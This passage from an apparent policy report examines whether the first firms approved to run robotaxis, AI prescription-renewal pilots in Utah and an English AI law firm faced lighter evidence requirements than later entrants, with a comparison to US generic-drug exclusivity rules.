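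Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to catch such errors, but she was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). The testing unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber had also turned off the Volvo's automatic braking because it wasn't compatible with Uber's own system. Uber told investigators that its later software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

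The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Arizona let companies test without first reviewing their safety plans. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to submit plans explaining how they would manage the risk of inattentive operators, and that it have independent experts evaluate those plans.

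A California permit might not have prevented the crash. California required a training program for test drivers, but not a second person in the car or a formal safety plan. Leaving the state therefore explains less about the crash than it first seems to.

The evidence that Uber was hurrying is stronger. Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that Uber's cars were struggling to go 13 miles without a driver intervening, while Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 in California. Staff were under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year. Takeover counts are a poor way to compare companies, but a gap that wide suggests Uber wasn't ready to halve its crews. However, Uber was competing for the market rather than for a permit, because Arizona had no first approval to win.

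### Cruise's lead and collapse

In June 2021, Cruise, which General Motors owned, became the first company in the CPUC's pilot for driverless passenger rides, according to The Verge Today's *Cruise gets permit from California to provide passenger test rides*. It had already complained that getting deployment permits from both agencies could take more than two years. All Global News' *Robotaxi companies get the green light to charge for rides in California* reports that Cruise called this "an unacceptable timeframe given the pressing need".

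On 5 November 2021, Cruise applied to charge for driverless rides. Its application is the first entry in the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. Co-founder Kyle Vogt had taken the company's first driverless passenger ride in San Francisco four days earlier.

The CPUC approved the application in June 2022 but restricted the service. Cruise could run 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, according to TaxiPoint's *Fully Autonomous Fare Paying Taxis Arrive*. It couldn't operate in heavy rain, fog or smoke.

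By early 2023, Cruise had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel. That April it reported 54 percent fewer collisions over those miles than human drivers have in a comparable setting. On 10 August the commissioners voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had opposed the expansion and counted 55 cases that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

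On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day but didn't tell them about the dragging. The DMV said the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had played the full video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

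Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" mentality toward regulators. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. The lawyers didn't conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone. Employees had meant to play the video instead of describing the dragging, but a poor internet connection disrupted it in some meetings. Managers were also preoccupied with correcting news reports that their car had caused the first impact.

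Cruise later agreed to a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false one. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand.

Commercial pressure probably explains how fast Cruise expanded. GM had announced a target of $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025, and insiders told The New York Times that Vogt put speed before safety because he wanted to dominate Waymo. It is less clear that pressure caused the dragging, because several more months of testing might not have revealed the software error behind it, which occurred in a very unusual crash.

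Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging on bad judgment and hostility toward regulators, rather than on a race with competitors. But by then Cruise had a valuable permit to protect. A company that could lose its permit over one crash has a reason to tell officials as little as possible, even if no rival is close behind.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was early but not always first. It received California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018, and in 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, the state where Uber had tested. But in 2019 it was the fourth company to enter the CPUC's passenger pilot, after Zoox, AutoX and Pony.ai, Andrew Hawkins reported. It joined the driverless pilot in November 2022 (TechYes, 2022), 17 months after Cruise. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*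 describes how San Francisco challenged Waymo's August 2023 permit in court and lost.

Waymo has published far more safety data than its rivals. A 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for unreported injuries and for the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 92 percent fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

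The researchers worked for Waymo, which is a reason to check the figures but not to dismiss them. Waymo publishes the underlying data, and companies must report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can repeat much of the work. A more serious criticism is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers in old cars. That average is a fair baseline for judging whether Waymo makes the streets safer, but a regulator might reasonably expect a machine to match a sober and attentive driver. The paper also excluded freeways, and serious crashes are rare enough that the 85 percent figure is imprecise.

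A good average can also hide a specific weakness. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin found that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October, and Waymo recalled its software in December. The district had counted at least 19 violations, some after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. No children were hurt, so the violations didn't appear in injury counts.

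### Tesla, Britain and Germany

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor the car. Texas didn't require a permit at the time. Lawmakers had just voted to require state authorization, but the requirement took effect later. Tesla has its headquarters in Austin, so the lack of a permit requirement may not have been its main reason for starting there.

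In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla used human drivers with driver-assistance software. The CPUC therefore didn't consider it an autonomous vehicle service in March 2026, as a commission official explained in The Rideshare Guy's *How the CPUC Handles AV Permits, Data, and Enforcement*. Tesla could gain customers without going through the steps that Waymo did. If it wants to remove the drivers, only miles driven under a DMV testing permit will count toward its first 50,000. The CPUC may also close this gap, since CPUC (2025) included driver-assistance systems in the scope of its new rulemaking.

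Tesla has disclosed much less than Waymo. In its 2025 reports to NHTSA on crashes in Austin, it withheld the descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could count them but couldn't judge who or what had caused them. An early firm that keeps its evidence private also gives regulators little to use when they assess the next applicant.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than Waymo's comparison with the average human driver. The full system is due in the second half of 2027, but in June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026. A taxi-like service needs a passenger permit, which can last up to five years, and the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. California refused to give its cities such a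 veto. Local consent lets British cities keep out a service they consider unsafe, but it also gives companies a reason to compete for the first approval in each city.

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles on approved routes since 2021, provided the operator has a trained technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves the area where it will run. A company can therefore reuse its vehicle approval in a second city, but must show again that the local roads are suitable.

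### Whether the first firms brought less evidence

Cruise is the best example for the claim that first movers apply with little evidence. It applied to charge for driverless rides four days after first carrying a passenger without a driver, while Waymo had run a public driverless service in Phoenix for two years before it applied. But the CPUC took seven months to decide, and it allowed Cruise only 30 cars, running at night. By the larger approval in August 2023, the two companies had more similar evidence. Each had completed its first million driverless miles by that February, and each had published an analysis of its crashes.

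They also had different amounts to gain from being first. Cruise spent 14 months as the only company that could charge for driverless rides in California, but it had too few cars to earn much from them. Waymo then overtook it. Nuro gained even less from its early permit. In December 2020 it became the first company with a DMV deployment permit, for delivery vehicles, but in 2026 it was back at the testing stage with a robotaxi. It received a driverless testing permit in April and permission to carry passengers with a safety driver in May (Awan, 2026), though it couldn't yet charge them. Nuro said this made it one of five companies with both permits (Future Transport-News, *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*). The companies that went first therefore gained little lasting advantage from their permits, which counts against the first premise.

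Uber doesn't fit the comparison well because it had no application to prepare. Dropping the second crew member saved money and effort, but it didn't reduce the evidence available to a regulator, because no regulator had asked for any.

### What the stages caught

California's staged permits did catch some problems early. In late 2021 the DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit, about six months after granting it, because one of the company's cars had hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt, and the company had no paying driverless passengers yet.

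The permit stages had little chance of catching Cruise's dragging problem. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by the autumn of 2023. If such a failure happens once in 5 million miles, a fleet of 30 cars that each drive 100 miles a night would take more than four years to drive that far. A small first stage limits how many people a rare fault can hurt, but it is a poor way to find the fault. To find it, a company would have to recreate unusual crashes on a test track or in simulation, including what the car does after it hits someone.

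The CPUC also loosened the limits despite a warning. The fire department's 55 incidents were evidence that the cars handled unexpected situations badly, even though few people had been hurt. CPUC rules focused on passengers, and the DMV had already approved the cars for the roads, so each agency could treat the problem as partly the other's. Neither made Cruise solve it before the August vote. That supports the fourth premise, that regulators let weak evidence through, although Cruise had driven plenty of miles by then and specifically lacked evidence about emergencies.

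Once the DMV knew about the dragging, it acted quickly. The permit system let it take Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads 22 days after the crash, without first winning a lawsuit. But a system that relies on companies' own accounts of their crashes can fail when a company leaves something out. Requiring companies to hand over the full video and sensor data within a day of any injury would reduce that risk.

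### How one firm's failure affected the others

Arizona did little after the Tempe crash. The NTSB criticized the state in 2019 for still having no safety review for companies wanting to test. It also asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing self-driving systems. NHTSA (2020) acknowledged the recommendation, but the agency left the assessments voluntary. It did start requiring crash reports in 2021.

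California tightened its oversight of self-driving cars after Cruise's crash. The CPUC adopted new reporting requirements in November 2024. The DMV's 2026 rules let it limit a company's fleet size, operating area, speed or weather conditions without suspending the whole permit, whereas in August 2023 it had relied on Cruise's cooperation to shrink the fleet. The rules also require companies to answer firefighters' calls within 30 seconds and to move their cars out of an emergency area when officials tell them to. The crash was only one reason for these changes, since San Francisco's complaints covered Waymo as well as Cruise.

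The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) automatically suspends a company's permission to carry passengers when the DMV suspends its permit, but CPUC rules don't clearly explain how the company gets that permission back. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) proposed that CPUC staff restore it once the company shows that it has fixed the cause of the suspension. San Francisco's airport and its transport agency wanted to deny staff that power in most cases, including any in which a company had misled the commission.

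The effect on Waymo took longer to appear, as the time between each of its CPUC applications and the decision shows.

| Application to charge for driverless rides | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, parts of San Francisco at night | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 |
| Waymo, San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Waymo, Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
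| Waymo, San José and nearby areas | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Waymo, more of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The first two rows don't fit Stern's finding that regulators take longer over the first product of a kind. Waymo waited a month longer than Cruise. However, two cases are weak evidence, and Waymo asked for much more than Cruise's 30 cars at night. Less than five months after Cruise lost its permits, the CPUC approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles in six weeks. Staff decided that application and the later ones without a new vote by the commissioners, which helps explain the speed.

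The 2026 review took much longer because staff asked for more information about children riding alone and about what happens to passengers when service breaks down. Only a large service would reveal these problems. Waymo's own growth therefore seems to have caused its longest recent delay, although Cruise's failure helped bring about stricter rules for everyone.

The stricter rules burden new companies more than established ones. Waymo and Cruise got their first deployment permits without a minimum mileage or a safety case, while a company that starts now needs both. If the extra requirements make its cars safer, the public benefits, but the later start also protects Waymo's lead. Congress could still undo much of this with the SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill that Sidley says would stop states from restricting the introduction of self-driving systems whose makers have developed a safety case. California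 would then have much less power to raise its requirements after the next failure.

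## The first AI prescribing pilots and the first AI law firm

Utah was the first American state to let an AI service renew prescriptions. It has since approved other companies for the same task and first entrants for other tasks. Because the state publishes its agreements, outsiders can compare what it required of the first applicant with what it required of later ones. England provides a second example, having authorized Garfield, a law firm built around AI, but the regulator there has published much less.

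### How Utah approves a pilot

The agency that regulates the profession must sign every Utah agreement, and in health care that is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for health care companies. After an informal conversation, the company writes a proposal of 2 to 10 pages and discusses it with the office. It then writes an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, covering the clinical task, the technology, the risks and the rollout. If the office is satisfied, it sends this proposal to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience.

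After another meeting, and sometimes revisions, the company gives officials a demonstration version they can try to break, along with its customer terms, privacy policy and insurance policy. The company and the state then negotiate an agreement, and the state publishes it with the extended proposal attached, minus any trade secrets.

None of these steps requires a company to test a minimum number of cases before it applies. The office scores proposals against a rubric, but applicants don't have to satisfy every item, and officials generally accept "concrete commitments" to add a feature or safeguard later. This flexibility is sensible for products nobody has regulated before, but it also lets a hurried company submit a promise instead of the test results a slower company would have.

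Once the service is running, the company reports data every month and meets officials to discuss it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also expects a public report each quarter, including a comparison of how often reviewers disagree with the AI and with each other. The first period can last up to 12 months, and the office may grant two 12-month extensions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

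A company whose only problem is an unclear rule may not need a waiver. Utah's *H.B. 320*, a 2026 law, defines a "joint interpretation agreement", in which the company, the AI office and a regulator clarify how an existing rule applies to an AI system.

The value of a Utah waiver also depends on the federal government. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. But in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asked whether a prescribing AI is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. If the FDA decided it was, Utah's first movers could suddenly lose their lead.

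### What Doctronic agreed to

Doctronic and state officials signed the first prescribing agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The company's proposal, attached to the agreement, is ten pages long, plus a list of drugs. Ten pages is the maximum length of a short proposal under the process the office now describes.

Under the proposal, physicians would check every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000, and then 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. None of the proposal's benchmarks had figures, and some don't measure safety. For example, one benchmark was the share of eligible requests that the AI approves without modification, which could be high because the requests were easy or because the AI failed to catch problems.

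Doctronic's main evidence was its study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81 percent of the time. The company also wrote that its system had handled more than 14 million chats. It was asking only to renew prescriptions, but it cited no test of that task.

The agreement also gave Doctronic a reason to launch quickly that was unrelated to rivals. Its 12 months began on the day of signing, but the state didn't announce the service until more than ten weeks later, on 6 January 2026. If patients couldn't use the service before then, a fifth of the waiver period had already passed. The state later removed this pressure for Nolla Health, which treats acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's year only when customers can use its service and the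 company has notified the office.

The fees can't have been the reward for being first. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, patients pay $4 for a renewal, so the first 250 renewals would bring in $1,000, before the cost of the physicians who check them. Doctronic also wasn't the only company in the market for long, because Legion had an agreement for psychiatric drugs by April 2026.

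Publicity was probably worth more. The agreement barred Doctronic from mentioning it in advertising or the media without the office's written approval, and stated that it was not an endorsement. But the Utah Department of Commerce then issued its own press release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. In it, the senator who sponsored the law behind the waivers spoke of how "we lead the nation in responsible healthcare policy". A second company renewing prescriptions can't easily get a headline like that. The release also suggests that Utah saw some benefit in being first, which could make a regulator more willing to accept thin evidence.

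### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the service. They also argued that a refill is more than paperwork, because the prescriber has to consider side effects, new drug interactions, the dose and whether the drug still works. Doctronic had written in its proposal that starting with refills would let the medical board learn from the experience, and had promised to share benchmark results with the board.

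The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, mainly because a physician still approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. Officials added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They also noted that the board's role is advisory, and complained that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. They invited the board to look at the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and help find specialists to review them.

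The state's main reason is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, provided the reviewing doctors were paying attention, but it doesn't address the complaint about consultation. Consulting the board might well have improved the plan. Two weeks later, the AI office proposed new precautions for several drugs after members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticized them. The reviewers before launch had removed some risky drugs but left these on the list.

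The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed its procedure. The medical board's new AI working group and outside clinicians now see proposals before approval, and the office says third-party evaluators will also vet new ones. Doctronic's application therefore got less outside scrutiny than the next first mover's will.

### What the state proposed in May

In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the office considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a network that can show which prescriptions a patient has filled but doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings or a doctor's notes.

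The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring either the record or a free telehealth visit, but preferred to have Doctronic recommend these and note why patients declined. It argued that ordinary refills are often based on no better information. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of many drugs using only the pharmacy's own records, and doctors' offices often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults had no primary care provider, so a requirement could exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help. The office also cited an estimate linking 125,000 American deaths a year to patients who stop taking their medicine.

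These are serious arguments, though the office acknowledged that past records matter most in long-term treatment and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor at least meets the patient. Its claim that the drug list had already excluded the medicines for which records matter most is less convincing, because in the same memorandum the office proposed requiring recent blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and current laboratory values for three drugs that prevent clots.

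The office had also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service, which included a clause that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap for a typical patient would have been $200. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot.

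This matters because liability can keep a firm careful when the regulator requires little evidence, as Rogers found with medical devices. The October agreement had preserved patients' legal remedies, and a court might have refused to enforce Doctronic's terms, but a patient who read them could reasonably have decided that suing was pointless. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy fixed this problem in Nolla's agreement, which forbids such disclaimers and requires the company to submit its terms for review before launch.

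### Early results and the question of an extension

After about three months of operation, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office had received two monthly reports, which at first focused on core safety measures. It didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, though people had praised the service's 24-hour availability and support for several languages. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

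Physicians approved every renewal, so this record can't show what would have happened without them. The five-month agreement rates are more useful for that. Even counting second opinions, they would not have met Legion's requirement of more than 98 percent, although some of the disagreements were only requests for more information.

The fourth premise, that regulators accept thin evidence, is therefore only partly right here. Utah let Doctronic start without any tests of renewals, but in April the company was still in the first phase, with doctors checking everything.

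It is unclear whether the state extended the pilot after October 2026. The original agreement allowed Doctronic one extension of up to 12 months, which it had to request at least 30 days before its year ended. The office's FAQ, which already covers the pilots approved that autumn, gives October 2026 as the end of the term, calls any continuation "a decision this office has to make" and records no decision. It also lists Doctronic among the companies covered by its answers on refills, which suggests but doesn't prove that the pilot continued. If the waiver lapsed before doctors stopped checking renewals in advance, Doctronic never got the savings on doctors' time that would make AI prescribing profitable.

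### From 250 cases in total to 250 in each group

Dinsmore and Medical Economics both describe Doctronic's first stage as 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement sets a single total. According to the FAQ, the single total is correct, but the rule has since changed. Each group of medications now advances separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. The office also removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

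The FAQ doesn't give a date for the change. The press accounts may have been wrong when they appeared, or the two sides may have agreed on the stricter rule around the time of the launch. If they did agree on it then, the regulator noticed the weakness before the medical board complained, which would count in her favor.

If the groups match the nine classes in Doctronic's drug list, the company now needs at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, 250 for each group, to move every group forward. It will probably need many more, because some groups are small. If patients requested every drug equally often, Doctronic would process about 9,600 renewals before reaching 250 for the five drugs that prevent clots. Doctors could stop checking blood-pressure prescriptions in advance while still checking every one for an anti-clotting drug. A good record on easy cases would no longer be enough to end advance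 review of dangerous ones.

### Utah's seven health pilots

Utah's first relief agreement, in December 2024, was with ElizaChat, an app schools can offer teenagers to support their mental wellness (TechBuzz News, 2024). The second was with Dentacor, whose AI helps diagnose specific dental conditions (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the state had approved three more pilots. These were Nolla; August AI, which will renew routine prescriptions; and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercises for women. August AI and Expect Fitness hadn't started by 8 October.

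The table lists the pilots roughly in order of signing. The column on possible harm is a judgment based on each task, not a record of injuries.

| Pilot | Task | Possible serious harm | Evidence offered | Cases checked before the AI acts alone, and benchmark | Outside review before approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat, December 2024 | Wellness chats for teenagers | Missing a suicidal student | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
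| Dentacor, 2025 | Help with dental diagnosis | Missed or wrong diagnosis | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Doctronic, October 2025 | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Bleeding, or treatment that no longer suits the patient | 500 urgent-care visits | At first 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per drug group; agreement with physicians, no figure | Several medical professionals, but not the medical board |
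| Legion, by April 2026 | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | Missing suicidal thoughts or mania | Unclear | 250 requests; more than 98% agreement | Practicing specialists |
| Nolla, autumn 2026 | First prescriptions and refills for acne | Wrong diagnosis, or treatment during pregnancy | More than 96% agreement, by the company's count | 100 patients; at least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops | Outside clinicians and the medical board's working group |
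| August, autumn 2026 | Routine renewals | Treatment that no longer suits the patient | Unclear | Unclear | Outside clinicians and the medical board's working group |
| Expect Fitness, autumn 2026 | Pelvic floor exercise plans | Missing a condition that needs a doctor | Unclear | Unclear | Outside clinicians and relevant licensing boards |

Published accounts of Nolla's conditions differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, physicians review the AI's prescriptions daily, after it issues them. After that, they review a weekly sample. The FAQ describes two independent physicians approving each prescription in the first stage, a weekly review in the second and monthly samples of at least 10 percent in the third. It also refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot can advance, which doesn't fit a first stage of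 100 patients. The FAQ may describe a general model that the office adapts to each company.

### Whether the pioneers had it easier

Doctronic and Legion are the fairest comparison because both renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic's requirements were lighter at the start because only Legion had to reach a set agreement rate.

Differences in risk don't explain this very well. The office says it demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm. Legion's patients can be at risk of suicide, but its agreement excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines, and its AI must hand over to a person at any sign of suicidal thoughts or mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's list was far broader and included drugs that can cause serious bleeding. Under the office's policy, Doctronic should have faced requirements at least as strict as Legion's.

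The order of the applications explains the difference better, but that doesn't mean there was a race. The office had never written a prescribing agreement before, and would probably have left gaps however patiently the applicant had worked. No public evidence suggests that Doctronic knew of a close rival or cut short any tests. Its agreement classifies the application as a protected record, so if a rival had existed, neither company could easily have seen the other's progress. In Bai's model, a hidden rival can make firms investigate less, but nobody has shown that this happened in Utah.

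The revised rule also ended Doctronic's easier start. Doctronic now needs 250 cases in every drug group, while Legion needs 250 in psychiatry alone, so the two companies face about the same amount of checking for each kind of drug. If later applicants expect the state to correct weak terms in this way, they have less to gain from filing early with little evidence.

Nolla is the first mover in initial prescriptions, which are harder than renewals because no doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. Yet its first stage has 100 patients, compared with 250 requests in Legion's, and its benchmark is 95 percent rather than 98. This looks like another case of a first mover getting easier terms because it went first.

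Here, though, risk is a reasonable explanation. Nolla may prescribe only acne creams and gels, and only to adults. Its system must turn away anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding or has severe acne, and it chooses from preapproved treatments. Most mistakes would probably mean irritated skin or a few wasted weeks. A hundred patients with one condition may also reveal more about Nolla's AI than 250 patients across 192 drugs would about Doctronic's. Nolla faces some stricter rules than Doctronic did at first. For example, it must report a severe injury to regulators within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back under physician review.

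The benchmark is harder to defend. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases, so it would only have to roughly repeat that result to meet the 95 percent threshold. With 100 cases, a service whose true agreement rate was 93 percent would still pass about 29 percent of the time. Nolla has also registered a study of AI medical interviewing with 30 clinicians, but ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis* lists it as still recruiting, and nothing links it to the Utah application.

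Seven pilots with no control group can support only weak conclusions. The tasks differ, and two of the services hadn't started by October. Meanwhile, the office was gaining experience and facing more public criticism, so the requirements might have tightened even if no company had cared about being first. The agreements show that Utah asked too little of its first prescribing company and later asked for more, but not that competition caused the problem. The three refill pilots could provide a better test if the state published the same figures for each, including how much testing each company had done before it applied.

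### Garfield, the first AI law firm

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorized Garfield.Law, the first firm it had approved to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps small and medium-sized businesses in England and Wales recover debts of up to £10,000. Its software drafts letters demanding payment and guides clients through the small claims process up to trial.

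Garfield needed no waiver because it became an ordinary law firm, with named solicitors responsible for whatever the software produces. Before approving the firm, the regulator asked its owners how they would check the quality of the work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It also asked about hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes present as fact.

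Two limits on the service address these risks. The software can't propose case law, which removes the risk that it will invent precedents, as language models are known to do. It also takes no step without the client's approval, but this is a weaker safeguard, because a builder chasing an unpaid invoice will notice a wrong amount but may not notice that the claim names the wrong company. The person who receives a mistaken claim isn't Garfield's client and never approved anything, yet if she ignores it, a court judgment could damage her credit record.

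The regulator's announcement didn't include the number of test cases or an error rate, so outsiders can't calculate a safety margin for Garfield. They also can't tell whether later AI law firms submitted more evidence, since the regulator doesn't publish applications. Garfield's example suggests that a later firm would have to show that it meets the ordinary duties of a law firm and can explain how it controls the particular risks of AI. A rival can freely copy the two limits. In 2026 it could also apply for advice from the Advisory AI Growth Lab, which didn't exist when Garfield applied.

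Being first was probably worth less to Garfield than a first waiver is to a prescribing company, because Garfield's authorization did not keep competitors out. An established law firm could offer a similar service the next day by having a solicitor take responsibility for the software's work, and much legal advice in England needs no authorization. Garfield's main advantage over later firms is the title of first AI law firm, which may attract customers and investors. But that is a small reason to skimp on testing, especially when the owners' own solicitors would be accountable for the mistakes.

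### Harm in Utah's legal services sandbox

Utah's supreme court opened the state's other sandbox in 2020 for new kinds of legal business, and tried to count harm directly. It named three kinds of harm: a client gets a wrong or inappropriate legal result, fails to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buys an unnecessary service. Participating businesses had to report data regularly, and the court's innovation office published summaries, which recorded only a handful of complaints about harm across tens of thousands of services.

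That is mildly reassuring, and it is more than the fintech sandboxes published. But a tenant who loses her home because nobody told her about a defense may never learn that she had one. If only one harmed client in fifty complained, the true rate of harm would be fifty times the reported one. The low count is also weak evidence about AI, because lawyers still did or supervised the work in most of these businesses.

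The court's definition of harm may be more useful than its count. The three legal harms concern what happened to the client, whereas Utah's prescribing pilots mostly measure agreement with physicians, which is quick to record. Finding the legal harms takes longer because someone has to review a case after it closes, and a company hurrying to finish its first stage would have little reason to volunteer for that.

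## Rules that weaken the race without closing the market

Utah required too little of its first prescribing company and tightened the terms afterwards. A regulator could instead set the terms before anyone applies, or reduce what a firm gains by arriving first. The United States has tried both in its generic drug law, after a reward for being first started a race.

### How a reward for filing first created a race

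Under a 1984 US law, a company can sell a copy of an existing drug without repeating the original trials if it shows that the copy delivers the same medicine to the body. When the original is still under patent, the company can argue that the patent is invalid or doesn't cover its copy, at the risk of a lawsuit. Congress wanted such challenges because they bring cheaper drugs to market sooner, so it promised the first company to file a challenge a 180-day period during which the FDA can't approve a later challenger's copy.

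The reward caused little racing at first, because the FDA gave it only to a first filer that the patent owner had sued and that had won the case. Only three applicants qualified from 1984 to 1998, according to the FDA. In 1998 two federal appeals courts rejected that condition, so a company could earn the same 180-day reward by filing first, without winning in court. By July 2003 more than 60 applications had earned it, and companies were camping next to an FDA building to file first.

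An early filer still needed a "substantially complete" application. As Lietzan and Post explain in *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity* (2016), the FDA decided in 1992 to stop accepting applications without the required studies comparing the generic drug with the original. Critics worried about companies that "file first fix later". But when the FDA published its rule in 1994, it added that a company could still keep its place as first filer if the agency later found those studies inadequate.

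In July 2003 the FDA announced that companies filing on the same first day would share the reward, which ended the race to file minutes before a rival. Congress put sharing into law on 8 December 2003, for drugs whose patents nobody had challenged by then.

The December law also made it riskier to file a weak application. A first filer now normally loses the reward if it can't get tentative approval within 30 months. Tentative approval is the FDA's finding that only patents or other exclusivities prevent full approval. FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity* (2017) explains that if every first filer loses the reward, it doesn't pass to a later filer, and the FDA may approve the other applications.

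A company with first place can delay rivals that are better prepared. Ranbaxy was first in line to sell a generic version of the antiviral drug Valcyte. FDA Law Blog's *One Down, One to Go*, written by a law firm that had petitioned against Ranbaxy, reports that generic competition stalled while the company kept its place. The FDA eventually withdrew Ranbaxy's tentative approval and ended the company's claim to the reward for being first.

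Buyers also pay for the reward. The largest fall in price comes when a second generic arrives, and the full savings come with about six, according to *Forces influencing generic drug development in the United States*. A single winner can therefore delay the largest fall by six months, while two companies sharing the reward can bring it forward. AAM, the generic makers' lobby, objects to any change that makes the reward smaller or less predictable. Its *Hatch Waxman 180 Day Exclusivity Incentive Accelerates Patient Access First Generics* (2024) argues that fewer companies would then challenge patents. AAM's members collect the reward, but Zhang and Zhao's estimates give its argument some support.

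A government that authorizes AI services can create a similar reward by accident, because the first approved firm may be the only legal seller for a while. Congress got patent challenges in return for its reward, but a state gains little when one AI prescribing company files a month before another.

### Publishing the evidence requirement first

If a regulator publishes her evidence requirement before the first application, a firm in a hurry can't base its application on a guess about the least she would accept. This counters the third premise, that hurrying leads firms to submit thinner evidence. It also counters the fourth, that the regulator lets thin evidence through, because she has committed in advance not to.

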